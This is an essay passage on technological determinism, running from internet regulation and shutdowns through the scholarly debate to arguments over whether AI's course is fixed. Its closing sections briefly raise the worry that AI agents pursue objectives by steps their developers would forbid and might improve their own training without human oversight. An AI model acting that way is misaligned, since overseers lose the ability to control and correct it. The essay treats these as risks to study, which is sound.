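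Lower trust is not necessarily bad. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government, and elsewhere it made people more likely to notice actual corruption. But false stories also spread on phones, and the data cannot separate their effect from that of accurate information. In European elections, the average expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Better information about governments does not explain why only populists benefited.

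Access alone had little effect in the Beijing experiment but a large effect in the places this study covered. The most likely explanation is that people with an uncensored connection come across political news on sites they already use, in their own language and from people they know, whereas the Beijing students had to leave the Chinese platforms where their friends were and look for such news. If that is right, domestic platforms strengthened the effect of the filter.

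### Who may use the telephone line

Governments also differed on who could sell internet access. The Telecommunications Act that Barlow attacked required American telephone companies to lease parts of their local networks to competitors. A copper line can carry a call and broadband data at different frequencies, so a competitor could put its own equipment in the telephone exchange and sell broadband over the telephone company's line. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2000.

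The United States changed course in 2003, when the Federal Communications Commission began to phase out line sharing and exempted most new fibre from sharing requirements. In 2005 it ended the requirement that telephone companies sell transmission to independent internet providers, which had allowed thousands of small firms to open in the 1990s. Cable companies had generally never had to share their networks. Most American households soon had a choice between one telephone company and one cable company.

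Sharing probably lowered prices for European customers. In France a new company, Free, used leased lines to sell broadband for €29.99 a month from 2002, and its rivals had to respond. *Next Generation Connectivity*, a 2010 review of international evidence by Harvard's Berkman Center, concluded that sharing rules had contributed to lower prices and faster service in many countries. Countries that adopted strong sharing rules differed in other ways too, so comparisons within one country are more convincing. "Unbundling the Incumbent", a 2015 article by Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, compared small areas of Britain. It found that competitors using leased lines improved speeds but, in the mature market, did not increase the share of households with broadband, while competition from cable did.

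The evidence on investment is less favourable to sharing. A company that lays fibre bears the loss if few people subscribe, but may have to lease the network to rivals at a regulated price if it succeeds. "Regulation and Investment in Network Industries" (Grajek and Röller, 2012), a study of more than 70 European telephone companies, found that stronger access rules reduced investment by the established companies and by individual competitors. In the United States, Hazlett and Caliskan (2008) found that subscriptions to telephone-line broadband grew faster after the sharing rules were relaxed.

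Christopher Yoo's *U.S. vs. European Broadband Deployment* (2014) makes the strongest case against sharing rules. At the end of 2012, 82 percent of American households could buy a connection of at least 25 megabits a second, compared with 54 percent in Europe. In rural areas the figures were 48 and 12 percent. Yoo found that slow connections were cheaper in the United States and fast ones cheaper in Europe. But most American homes already had access to a cable television line, which was relatively cheap to upgrade, while Italy and Greece had almost none. Part of the American lead therefore came from a network that predated the sharing rules.

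Sharing seems to have given customers a better deal on existing copper lines but somewhat weakened the incentive to replace them. The expense of digging up streets limited competition in both places, as it had with electricity, but regulators decided whether customers could choose between companies on the same wire.

### Concentration and cheap copying

A few large platforms came to dominate the internet under very different governments. Google and Facebook led in the United States and most of Europe. China excluded them, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu led there instead. Politics strongly influenced which companies won, but keeping out the American ones did not produce a market of many small firms.

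One explanation is the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents use one messaging service and 40 use another. A newcomer can reach more people on the first, so that service grows faster. But if each service had to deliver the other's messages, the newcomer could reach all 100 people on either. Email works this way because any provider can exchange messages with any other. Messaging apps could have worked the same way, but their owners generally had no reason to allow it, and for many years no major government required it.

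Weak competition policy is the other explanation. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and American and European authorities allowed both deals. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default in browsers and on phones. Google spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. Network effects matter less in search than in messaging, because people don't need their friends to use the same search engine. More searches do, however, give a company more data to improve its results.

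Network effects and the low cost of serving extra users explain why one or two firms repeatedly came to dominate their markets. Competition policy better explains why those firms could buy likely challengers and pay to keep their position. Neither China nor the United States restricted mergers or required messaging services to connect with each other while the platforms were growing, so concentration in both countries does not show that it was inevitable.

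Courts and regulators have begun to test the alternative. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open some services to competitors, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta, Facebook's owner, €200 million for breaking it. In November 2025 WhatsApp announced that its European users would be able to exchange messages with users of two small rival services. American courts were more cautious. In September 2025 the judge in the search case limited Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data, but did not make it sell its browser. In November another judge ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly, citing competition from TikTok and YouTube. TikTok's rise is a problem for the network-effects explanation, since it attracted hundreds of millions of people without their friends having to move first. It recommends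 videos by strangers, so its appeal depends less on whether a user's friends have joined.

Copying a digital file also costs almost nothing under any government. In 2016, Barlow pointed out in Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* that the file-sharing system BitTorrent had survived even though lawsuits could close services such as Napster. BitTorrent has no central company to sue. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by roughly 40 percent between 2001 and 2014, then recovered as people paid for streaming. Copyright law could not make copying expensive again, but it helped record companies license their catalogues and collect payment from streaming services.

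### Shutdowns and age limits in 2025 and 2026

The bluntest way for a government to control the internet is to shut it off, which is possible because most people connect through a few licensed companies. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counted a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns in 2024. The Wire (2026) reports shutdowns in 28 countries in 2016. Armed conflict was the most common trigger in 2025, with 125 cases. In Myanmar, nine parties imposed 95 shutdowns. Tanzania's government cut off the whole country for five days during the October 2025 election while its forces shot protesters.

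Some democracies also shut down the internet. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that India had imposed more than twice as many shutdowns as any other country, almost all of them local. It also found that Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria now use shutdowns during public exams. Totals depend heavily on what each tracker counts and can confirm. In early 2026 the Internet Society's running tally, *Internet Shutdowns*, listed only 96 since January 2025, in 14 countries. Access Now also counts the blocking of individual platforms, but its cautious total of 20 for Russia leaves out hundreds or thousands of disruptions it had not yet verified.

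Some shutdowns no longer have an obvious end. Access Now counted 75 that continued from 2025 into 2026, compared with 54 a year earlier. In October, *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reported that indefinite shutdowns were increasing each year. People can bypass local networks with satellite connections, but governments and armed groups have begun to target these too. Access Now recorded 14 such cases in 2025, up from four in 2024. According to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026), Iran reportedly also tried to block the satellite service Starlink when it imposed a near-total blackout on 8 January 2026 during protests.

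Democracies have also begun to require the age checks that Lessig foresaw. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages, 28 years after it struck down the indecency rules in the Telecommunications Act. Britain introduced similar checks in July 2025, and downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose sharply.

Australia went further with a law that, since 10 December 2025, has required major social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents and children face no penalty, so the law works through the companies, much as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted. In January 2026 the government said that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that the companies responded, but not how many children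 stopped using social media, since one child may have several accounts and some children will have opened new ones. It also doesn't show whether the children who stopped were better off.

The United States has even forced a change in a platform's ownership. Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American service or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American operations. The videos and phones stayed much the same, but a different company now answered to the American government.

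## The scholarly dispute over whether technology shapes society, 1967 to 2015

When TikTok's American service changed owners, a critic of technological determinism could point out that Congress had decided who would control it, and a determinist could answer that hundreds of millions of people were already using the app. Scholars have had this argument since Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), an essay collection edited by Smith and Leo Marx, credits an article by the economist Robert Heilbroner with reviving the argument among historians of technology.

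### Heilbroner's sequence of machines

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, found two claims in Marx's remark. One is that inventions come in a roughly fixed order in any society that wants to develop them. The other is that each stage of technology favours a certain kind of society.

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technology develops in a fixed order. Inventors often reach the same idea independently, as Baran and Davies did with packet switching in the 1960s. Most advances are small steps from what already exists, and people can often predict the general direction of the next ones. He explained the order by what each machine requires. A steam engine takes both some knowledge of steam and workshops that can cast large iron cylinders accurately; James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. Other industries must also adapt, which takes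 capital that a society accumulates slowly.

These requirements explain why nobody built a power station in 1500, but they do not show that somebody had to build one by 1900, or what kind it would be. The internet's protocols and their rival, OSI, needed much the same computers and telephone lines, but only the internet's protocols succeeded. Heilbroner said only that the idea was plausible enough to deserve more research.

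Heilbroner's second claim was narrower than Marx's. Factory machinery needs people who work in one place at fixed hours, and managers to coordinate them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machinery as capitalist countries, so he thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. The car plant at Gorky fits this well, since it had assembly lines and managers but no shareholders.

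Heilbroner borrowed the phrase "soft determinism" for his position because he accepted that society also affects technology. For example, interchangeable parts appeared in France and England before they became established in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He also thought determinism applied to a particular period, when markets and science were advancing technology and public control over it was still rudimentary. If he was right, stronger public institutions would make determinism less true.

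### Winner's two kinds of political machine

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that social explanations had gone too far, because they implied that only owners and interest groups mattered and that it made no difference which machine they chose. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that some machines are used to settle a conflict, and that others require or favour a certain kind of authority.

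His best example of the first is Cyrus McCormick II's harvesting machine factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick installed new moulding machines there at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost, so efficiency cannot explain the purchase. He abandoned them after three years, but by then unskilled workers operating them had replaced the skilled moulders who had organised a union.

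A machine can also shift power without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that saved growers about $5 to $7 a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blamed a long habit at public universities of doing research that helped large farms, and did not accuse the inventors of wanting this result. Despite the price, small growers might have been able to use the harvester by sharing machines through cooperatives, as other farmers had shared power lines.

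Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires authority is the atom bomb, because any government that keeps one, even a democratic one, needs a strict chain of command. Supporters of solar power made a weaker claim, that it suits a decentralised society but does not require one. Winner also distinguished authority inside a technical system from authority in the society around it. A ship may need a captain without its home country needing a dictator. But he worried that the first could lead to the second, for example if the need to guard plutonium fuel from thieves became a reason to spy on ordinary citizens.

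The business historian Alfred Chandler had concluded that railways and other large systems needed hierarchies of professional managers. Winner left open whether the systems needed these hierarchies or their owners merely preferred them. The assembly line suggests that both can be true of the same factory. Every car plant needed someone to coordinate the stations, but German workers helped choose the top managers and American workers did not.

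### The low bridges of Long Island

Winner's most famous example is also his weakest. Robert Moses, who directed the building of New York's parks and highways for decades, built about 200 low overpasses on Long Island, some with nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Moses did this to keep 12-foot buses off his parkways, and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the public park at Jones Beach. The story came from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974).

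In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story about Moses's bridges to two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with a planner who had noticed the bridges long after they were built. Parkways throughout the country already excluded buses and trucks, with one known exception near Washington. According to City Journal, a newspaper told motorists in 1924 that the Bronx River Parkway had "only cars allowed". People could also reach Long Island's beaches by ordinary roads. The story changed as scholars repeated it. One German article described Moses as an architect and credited Winner with discovering the bridges.

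The planning historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges. Eastbound clearances averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's Southern State Parkway and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on three comparable parkways, according to his results as quoted in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017). Campanella concluded that Shapiro was probably right. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* agrees, and adds that Moses also blocked a railway line to Jones Beach.

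The measurements are better evidence of what Moses wanted than of what the bridges did. Even the highest of these averages is only about 10 feet 3 inches, so a 12-foot bus would have had trouble on any of the four roads, but the rules already kept buses off them. Moses may have wanted a barrier that would outlast the rules, since a later government could lift a ban much more cheaply than raise a bridge. But Campanella also found that Moses provided for buses at another beach, Jacob Riis Park. McCormick's machines support Winner's argument better, because they did break a union.

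### The bicycle and social construction

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged determinism in a different way in "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984). They began with the groups of people who cared about a device, asked what problem each group wanted it to solve, and followed the disagreement until one design won.

Their main case was the bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a huge front wheel, so each turn carried the rider a long way. Athletic young men enjoyed its speed and danger. Older men feared being thrown over the handlebars, and women could hardly ride it in the long skirts that custom required. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretative flexibility" to describe how the same object could be a good bicycle to one group and a bad one to another.

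The meaning of the air-filled tyre changed as well. John Boyd Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until riders with air tyres began to beat them. Pinch and Bijker called the end of such a dispute "closure". Between 1879 and 1898, makers and riders settled on a low bicycle with a chain to the back wheel. Until then, which design was better had depended on who was riding, which people may miss if they look only at the final design.

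A determinist can reply that the physics limited where the dispute could end. A chain and gears let a small wheel travel as far with each turn of the pedals as a large one, and the rider has less far to fall. Once makers could produce good chains, the low bicycle was fast enough for the racers and safer for everyone else. The groups' disagreements do more to explain why the design took twenty years to settle than why the low bicycle won.

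Winner made a different complaint in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Constructivists, he wrote, explained where technologies came from but neglected their effects on people. They also left out people who never had a say in a design, because they followed the groups that took part in it. For example, governments and shipping interests bargained over the length of the shipping container, but the young people who would later have looked for work on the docks took no part, so a study of the negotiators would miss them.

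The sociologist Steve Woolgar had criticised Winner for the opposite fault: treating the effect of the bridges as a settled fact when other people might describe it differently. Joerges thought the warning was fair, but he also thought Woolgar and his followers had discussed texts about bridges and buses instead of the actual bridges and buses. Later constructivists paid more attention to users and to people whom designers had ignored, so Winner's complaint applies best to early constructivist work.

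### Technological momentum and Collingridge's dilemma

Thomas Hughes thought each side was right about a different stage in a technology's life. Society easily shapes a young system, but as the system matures, it gains trained staff, specialised machines, large structures and organisations that depend on it, and it increasingly shapes society. Hughes called this technological momentum.

In a 1969 article he illustrated it with the German chemical company BASF, which had learned to make nitrogen compounds under high pressure. Germany needed these for explosives in the First World War. After the war the company had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and it used them to develop a way to make petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with imported oil. In December 1933 the firm, by then part of IG Farben, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed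 it a price for the petrol. The company's past investment gave it a strong reason to sign, although the technology did not force it to.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve this dilemma, so he recommended choosing technologies that people could correct or abandon cheaply if they turned out badly.

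The four histories support both ideas for equipment and standards, but much less for the rules about who benefits.

| Technology | What became hard to change | What changed late |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, sold in London from the 1880s | Mixed voltages, which central London's companies still had in 1934 | Parliament created a board to build a national grid in 1926 |
| Moving assembly line, 1913 | Single-purpose machines, which kept Ford from making cars for about six months in 1927 | General Motors agreed to bargain with the union in 1937 |
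| Container shipping, 1956 | Box lengths, which an international body adopted in 1964 | Congress freed transport prices in the 1980s, and Britain ended dockworkers' guarantees in 1989 |
| Internet, from the ARPANET of 1969 | TCP/IP, which engineers defended against a replacement in 1992 | Australia set a minimum age for social media accounts in 2025 |

American car workers won their share of the gains more than two decades after the first moving line, though the line itself had hardly changed. British dockworkers lost their guarantees 33 years after the container was introduced. Political settlements can acquire momentum too, as when the electricity boards of 1947 inherited their boundaries from the old suppliers. But a new law could change the dockworkers' settlement without requiring anyone to scrap the cranes.

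Collingridge's point that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on fits the container, since Chinitz did not foresee the foreign competition it would bring to New York's factories. It does not fit the advertising cookie, because engineers recognised the danger of third-party cookies early and proposed an easy remedy. The browser companies had a commercial reason to ignore them, and understanding a technology early does little good for people who have no power over its makers.

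### Dafoe's typology

By the 1990s, scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as an accusation against each other. In Smith's collection, Bruce Bimber proposed calling a theory determinist only if it held that technology causes social effects by something like a law of nature, according to a review also titled *Does Technology Drive History?* He concluded that no such theory of history was plausible and that scholars should stop using the term.

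In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term for claims that emphasize, more than others do, technology's tendency to develop on its own and its tendency to shape society. Both tendencies are matters of degree, and a person can believe in one without the other. Heilbroner's fixed sequence concerns how technology develops, while Winner's argument about the atom bomb concerns how technology shapes society and would still hold if the bomb's invention had been a historical accident. In Hughes's account of momentum, both tendencies depend on a system's age.

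On this view, even someone who does not think machines control history can be a determinist. In a mild version of determinism, technologies have effects their makers never intended, as the tomato harvester did. In a stronger version, past investment narrows what people can later choose. In the strongest, societies have to adapt to a path of development that none of them can alter. Evidence for a mild version does not establish a stronger one, although people on both sides often argue as if it did.

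Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they studied. Historians who study one city or workshop over a few years find people arguing, bargaining and making choices that could have gone differently. Over a century and many countries, such choices may average out into a trend. London's resistance to large power stations, for example, looks decisive in 1905 but temporary over half a century.

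### How competition could make technology decisive

Dafoe proposed military and economic competition as the cause of this pattern across centuries. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising them, for many local reasons. When one of these makes a society richer or better armed, its rivals have to copy it, or they fall behind and may lose their independence. Eventually the surviving societies have much in common, even if none of them wanted that result.

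This mechanism works best over long periods because small advantages take time to matter. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow at 2 percent a year while the other grows at 1 percent. After ten years the first is only about 10 percent richer, and the second can easily stay as it is. After a century the first is about 2.7 times as rich and could support a much larger army.

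Dafoe called this theory "military–economic adaptationism" and treated it as one case of a more general process in which people produce variations and something selects among them. Selection can depend on things other than military and economic strength, such as riders' preferences in the case of the bicycle, so the general theory can include the constructivists' cases too.

Rival countries converged on mass production. The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Japan all acquired Ford's methods, which Link attributes largely to preparation for military competition. That competition pushed governments to make tanks, but it did not make them treat workers alike, because a government could make tanks with free unions or with forced labour.

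The United States and China are each other's main economic and military rivals, but their rules on blocking websites and on companies' liability for users' posts remain far apart more than twenty years after the Great Firewall began operating. A defender of Dafoe's theory could say that censorship puts China at too small a disadvantage to matter, perhaps because large domestic companies provide most of the services its economy needs, or that twenty years is too short a time for the rules to converge.

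Either answer may be correct, but together they could be used to explain away almost any failure to converge. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how much a country stood to lose by being different before they knew whether it had changed course. Rua's work on containers comes close to this, because the share of a country's trading partners that already had container ports is a rough measure of the pressure on that country and does not depend on what the country itself did. Nobody has an equally good measure for internet censorship.

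### Maas on divergent paths

Matthijs Maas, a researcher who came to this history by asking how much choice people have over AI, has collected cases that make technology look less predetermined, including a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that many of these seemed strategically promising, and that people at the time often thought their development was inevitable. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases in an early version of the list, and said that many needed much more investigation. The list shows that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many technologies people could have built but didn't.

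His other collection covers premodern societies that took unexpected technical paths. Pacific navigators made charts out of sticks, and the North American city of Cahokia had a complex hierarchy without writing. Cahokia counts against the idea that a large hierarchical society needs written records, the kind of requirement Winner discussed.

A determinist may object that such societies were not technological enough to count, but in *No True Scotland*, Maas considers five ways of drawing that line and rejects them all. The five tests are whether a society built impressive monuments, left lasting art, treated its people well, survived shocks better than its rivals, or contributed to the Industrial Revolution. The first two favour societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers of perhaps 400 to 700 feet in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually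 burned them down. The test of good treatment would exclude many empires whose inventions clearly mattered. Survival is a poor test because societies with simpler technology sometimes defeated richer ones, as the Sea Peoples did near the end of the Bronze Age.

The test based on the Industrial Revolution is the hardest to dismiss, and Heilbroner eventually adopted something like it. In a later essay for Smith's collection, he wrote that an "economic force field" guides technology under capitalism, and that technical change before capitalism looks more like chance. The historian Peter Perdue replied that farming societies were far from static and that industrialisation was not such a sharp break. Maas adds that slow change can help researchers, because they can observe the effects of one invention before the next arrives. He also notes that historians still disagree about whether coal, printing,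 population or culture started the Industrial Revolution, so they cannot say which earlier technologies led to it.

Maas is right that how long ago a society existed is a poor reason to ignore it, but his cases do not all test Dafoe's theory equally well. The theory would predict unusual paths in isolated societies, since they had no strong rivals to copy or fear. A premodern kingdom that kept an unusual technology for centuries beside hostile neighbours would be much stronger evidence that competition leaves room for choice.

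## Whether AI's effects are already fixed, 2023 to 2026

Technological determinism has recently become an argument for building AI faster. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that physical limits and economic incentives have already settled the rough course of civilisation, so people can only choose whether to speed it up. The three work at Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but does not make it wrong.

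### The argument for inevitable automation

Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues begin with the order of inventions. They argue that once the requirements for an invention exist, somebody usually produces it soon after. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, estimating that enough computing power to train a language model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

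Barnett and colleagues then argue that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions, from which they infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

They also argue that bans work only on technologies that have good substitutes. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but nothing could substitute for nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within five years. They think the worldwide restraint on human cloning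 proves little, because cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage.

In the last step of their argument, Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI which replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI which assists them, and that countries refusing it will fall far behind. For example, a cleaner using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This argument applies Dafoe's competition mechanism to almost every job.

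The evidence on inventions is selective, because patent records show cases where two inventors reached the same design, but there is usually no record of a technology that nobody pursued. Some controls also lasted a long time. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. Silk production did eventually spread, which fits the essay's claim that controls only delay a technology.

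A larger problem is that these premises are about which technologies arrive and reveal little about who gains from them. The Hall–Héroult process works equally well in a factory owned by a monopoly, a cooperative or a state. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. The histories of electricity and the docks show how much such rules can affect people's lives.

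The essay promises medical cures and great abundance but does not explain how people without jobs would obtain them. In another post, Mechanize predicted that governments would share the wealth widely, since they already tax the rich and spend heavily on welfare. That may be right, but those taxes and programmes were settled through politics. Barnett had earlier estimated a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Land and energy are scarce, so as AI workers multiply, each additional human or AI worker has less to work with and adds less output. If wages fell that far, most people would have to live on investments, benefits or charity.

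### Replies from critics and a fellow determinist

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes each step. He points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The example is evidence against the claim that societies always adopt the efficient solution. It is weaker evidence against the claim that competition forces them to adopt it, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts.

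Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues begin with technology in general and later limit the claim to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. If people judge whether an advantage is decisive only after seeing whether a ban failed, no failed prediction can count against the theory.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it when it could not compete with coal, costs fell as manufacturers produced more, and it now competes on price. This weakens the premise about bans, because a government that wants to avoid a harmful technology can pay to develop a substitute. He hopes AI that assists people could follow the same path, since individuals who want to keep earning would be a large market for it.

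Drago has an interest too, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users. He also relied partly on the unreliability of AI agents in 2025. That argument is weaker now, because *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. Another weakness of the comparison with energy is that solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, while nobody knows whether AI that needs a human partner can keep up with AI that does not.

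Ilija Lichkovski, another critic, stresses that single events can change history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. This is a good objection to the claim that the course of civilisation is fixed, but it does not show that anyone could have stopped the missiles from being invented. Lichkovski also notes that China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but printing with it was much harder in a script with thousands of characters. The same invention therefore had different effects in different places, although no legislature could easily have changed the script.

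The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. If governments and companies became better at acting together, past failures to control technology would be a poor guide to the future. That would undermine the premise about bans, but Kulveit gives little evidence that coordination is improving quickly enough. He describes a race between people trying to improve coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

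*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technological determinist, accepts far more of the argument. Its author thinks how a society produces things largely predicts its character. Rice farming, for instance, requires more cooperation over irrigation than wheat farming. The author fears AI for the same reason, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

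The author also argues that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is certain. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Delay can also do harm, since slowing the spread of self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. This is the strongest reply to the essay's conclusion, because the author accepts that automation will probably come but rejects the idea that its speed is the only thing left to choose.

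### Steering AI, and treating it as normal

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made a detailed case for steering technology in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that whether higher productivity raises wages depends on whether new machines also create new tasks for people, and whether workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Herrera (2026) draws partly on their work in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* to argue that the results also depend on whether organisations redesign jobs around the new tools.

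Taxes are one way governments influence what employers buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the employer pays $62,500 for the worker or $57,750 for the machine. The employer will choose the machine, even though it costs more before tax. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to tax labour and equipment more evenly.

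They also want developers to aim for different products. Acemoglu had made this argument before in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021). The paper criticises the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people and warns that this pursuit concentrates power in an engineering elite. But this approach depends on people being better than machines at some valuable tasks. Equal taxes would save the job in the example, but not if the machine cost $5,000. And if AI can also do the new tasks, creating more of them will not raise the demand for workers.

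The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep a larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that its economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. In that essay they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and in a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

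Kapoor and colleagues restated the view in November 2026 with more emphasis on rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects occur. They criticise AI executives who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's harshest critics share this belief. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and think technology must adapt to them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would study how to make testing faster rather than just note the delay.

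They are also more interested than before in whether AI could automate AI research. The 2025 essay rejected a "fast takeoff", in which AI capabilities would suddenly accelerate. The restatement proposes regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. That result applies to the agents of mid-2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better ones.

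The history of electric motors in factories supports the normal-technology view, since many owners waited for their old buildings to wear out. A company that subscribes to an AI service usually has no building to replace, though it may still need to reorganise its work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes the speed of AI adoption as unprecedented. Change that is slow across an economy can still be sudden for particular workers. Containers took 20 years to reach half of all countries, but Durban lost half its dockworker jobs within three years of their arrival there.

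### Where the comparison with electricity fails

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, warn that people who call AI the new electricity or the new printing press rarely say which property the two technologies share. They distinguish structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. The printing press inevitably made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but it split the Catholic Church only with the help of translators and of princes who protected the reformers.

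This is close to the distinction between technical features and political settlements, and just as hard to apply. Qadri and colleagues classify the weakened link between a claim and its source as structural in language models, because a model blends its sources before it produces an answer. But they acknowledge that the difficulty of seeing how a model reached an answer may be partly contingent, because companies could publish their training data and spend more on research into how models work.

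Electricity also had no goals. A motor turned when somebody switched it on, and the main political questions were who owned it and who benefited. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards an objective, and may choose steps its developer would have forbidden. Dividing the gains fairly would not solve that problem, so AI needs technical alignment as well as institutions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more dismissive in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests to 1990s science fiction and call its continued influence on debate a scandal. But the idea's origin does not show whether it is wrong, and an agent need not be superintelligent to pursue an objective by unwanted means.

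Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, and people moved into jobs the machines could not do. Electric motors replaced much lifting and carrying, but the new factories still needed operators, clerks and managers. AI that could do nearly all mental work and, with robots, nearly all physical work would leave few jobs that machines could not do.

Electric light and computers helped engineers improve technology, but the engineers still did most of the reasoning. If AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate and leave institutions less time to respond. The Wagner Act came 22 years after Ford's first moving assembly line, and Parliament created a national electricity grid more than forty years after companies began selling power in London. If institutions took that long to respond to AI, the most important decisions about it might already have been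 made.

Makrehchi is more hopeful because past societies eventually learned to govern every disruptive technology, including nuclear weapons. But only survivors can draw this lesson, and the nuclear record could have been much worse if Petrov had decided differently. Makrehchi's proposed tests of whether AI is breaking the pattern include whether AI systems start to improve their own training without human oversight, and whether laws, schools and labour markets can adapt within years or AI overwhelms them within months.

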